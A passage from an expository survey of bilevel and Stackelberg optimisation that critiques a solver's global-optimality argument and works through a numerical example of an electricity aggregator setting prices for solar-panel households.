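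The latest solver, which Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, alternates between solving a linear system whose matrix never changes and projecting onto the sphere. They report that it matches the accuracy of earlier solvers in less time. They also argue that it always finds a global optimum, because its limit points satisfy the KKT conditions and the duality gap is zero, but those two facts do not guarantee a global optimum. On the circle above, the point r = −1, s = 0 also satisfies the KKT conditions but has the largest squared error, 9/4. A KKT point is a global minimum if the objective plus the multiplier times the sphere constraint is convex, which is easy to check once the solver finishes.

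These exact results depend on having a single quadratic constraint. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (2026) notes that no convex reformulation is known for minimising a general quadratic function under two quadratic constraints, and gives one for a special case with diagonal matrices. *Hidden Convexity of the Joint Range of Three Quadratic Forms and Applications* (2026) extends the S-lemma under additional conditions.

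### Electricity prices for households with solar panels

In the last example, a restriction is exact. An aggregator trades electricity between the wholesale market and "prosumers", households that both use and produce power. It offers each household its own price for every period, and the household then decides how much to consume, sell and buy. *Bilevel Aggregator-Prosumers' Optimization Problem in Real-Time* (Shomalzadeh, Scherpen and Camlibel, 2021) shows that solving a convex problem gives the most profitable prices for the aggregator.

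Suppose a household generates 6 kWh by day and nothing in the evening, and would like to use 3 kWh in each period. Its total consumption is fixed at 6 kWh. Moving m kWh from the evening to the day costs it 10m² cents in inconvenience. It then sells 3 − m kWh by day and buys the same amount in the evening. If the evening price is e cents above the day price, the household chooses m = e/20. Wholesale prices are 10 cents by day and 30 in the evening, a difference of 20, so the aggregator's profit is

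(e − 20)(3 − e/20).

The maximum is 20 cents at e = 40, for example with prices of 10 and 50 cents. The household then moves 2 kWh and trades 1.

The formula holds only up to e = 60. Beyond that, the household has moved all its evening consumption and trades nothing, so the profit stays at zero. The full profit curve therefore has a hump followed by a flat stretch and is not concave. With many households, each may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. *A Real-Time Balancing Market Optimization with Personalized Prices* (2020) counts 3ⁿ such combinations for n households in a single period, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 households.

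Shomalzadeh and colleagues consider only prices at which the limits do not distort the household's response. Within that range the response is affine in the prices, like ticket purchases in the lottery with offsets, and the aggregator's problem is a convex quadratic program. This restriction shrinks the feasible set but does not exclude the best prices, because the aggregator never gains by pushing a household beyond the point where it reaches a limit. If a household is buying as much as it can, the aggregator can raise the price until the limit is about to stop binding, and sell the same amount for more money. If a household is selling as much as it can, the aggregator can similarly lower the price and buy the same amount for less.

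The argument requires that in every period

- the household's maximum consumption is at least its own generation, so that a household at its maximum is not a net seller,
- its minimum consumption is at most its own generation, so that a household at its minimum is not a net buyer, and
- its preferred consumption is above its minimum.

The aggregator and the wholesale market must also each buy and sell at a single price in each period. The condition on minimum consumption is demanding, because a household with solar panels generates nothing after dark, so its minimum consumption then has to be zero. Shomalzadeh and colleagues suggest that the aggregator ask households to declare a minimum of zero, but a household with a refrigerator cannot truthfully do so.

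Suppose the household in the example needs at least 2 kWh in the evening. It can then move at most 1 kWh, so it buys 2 kWh in the evening at any e above 20. The aggregator's profit is 2(e − 20), which has no upper limit. The convex problem restricts e to at most 20, so its maximum profit is zero. In this case the bilevel model itself needs a price cap or a rival supplier the household could switch to.

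The paper reports no numerical tests. The aggregator also has to know every household's preferences and limits to set the prices, and the 2020 paper calls it unrealistic to expect households to share this information. Because the new problem is convex, a distributed algorithm could solve it without collecting it all in one place.
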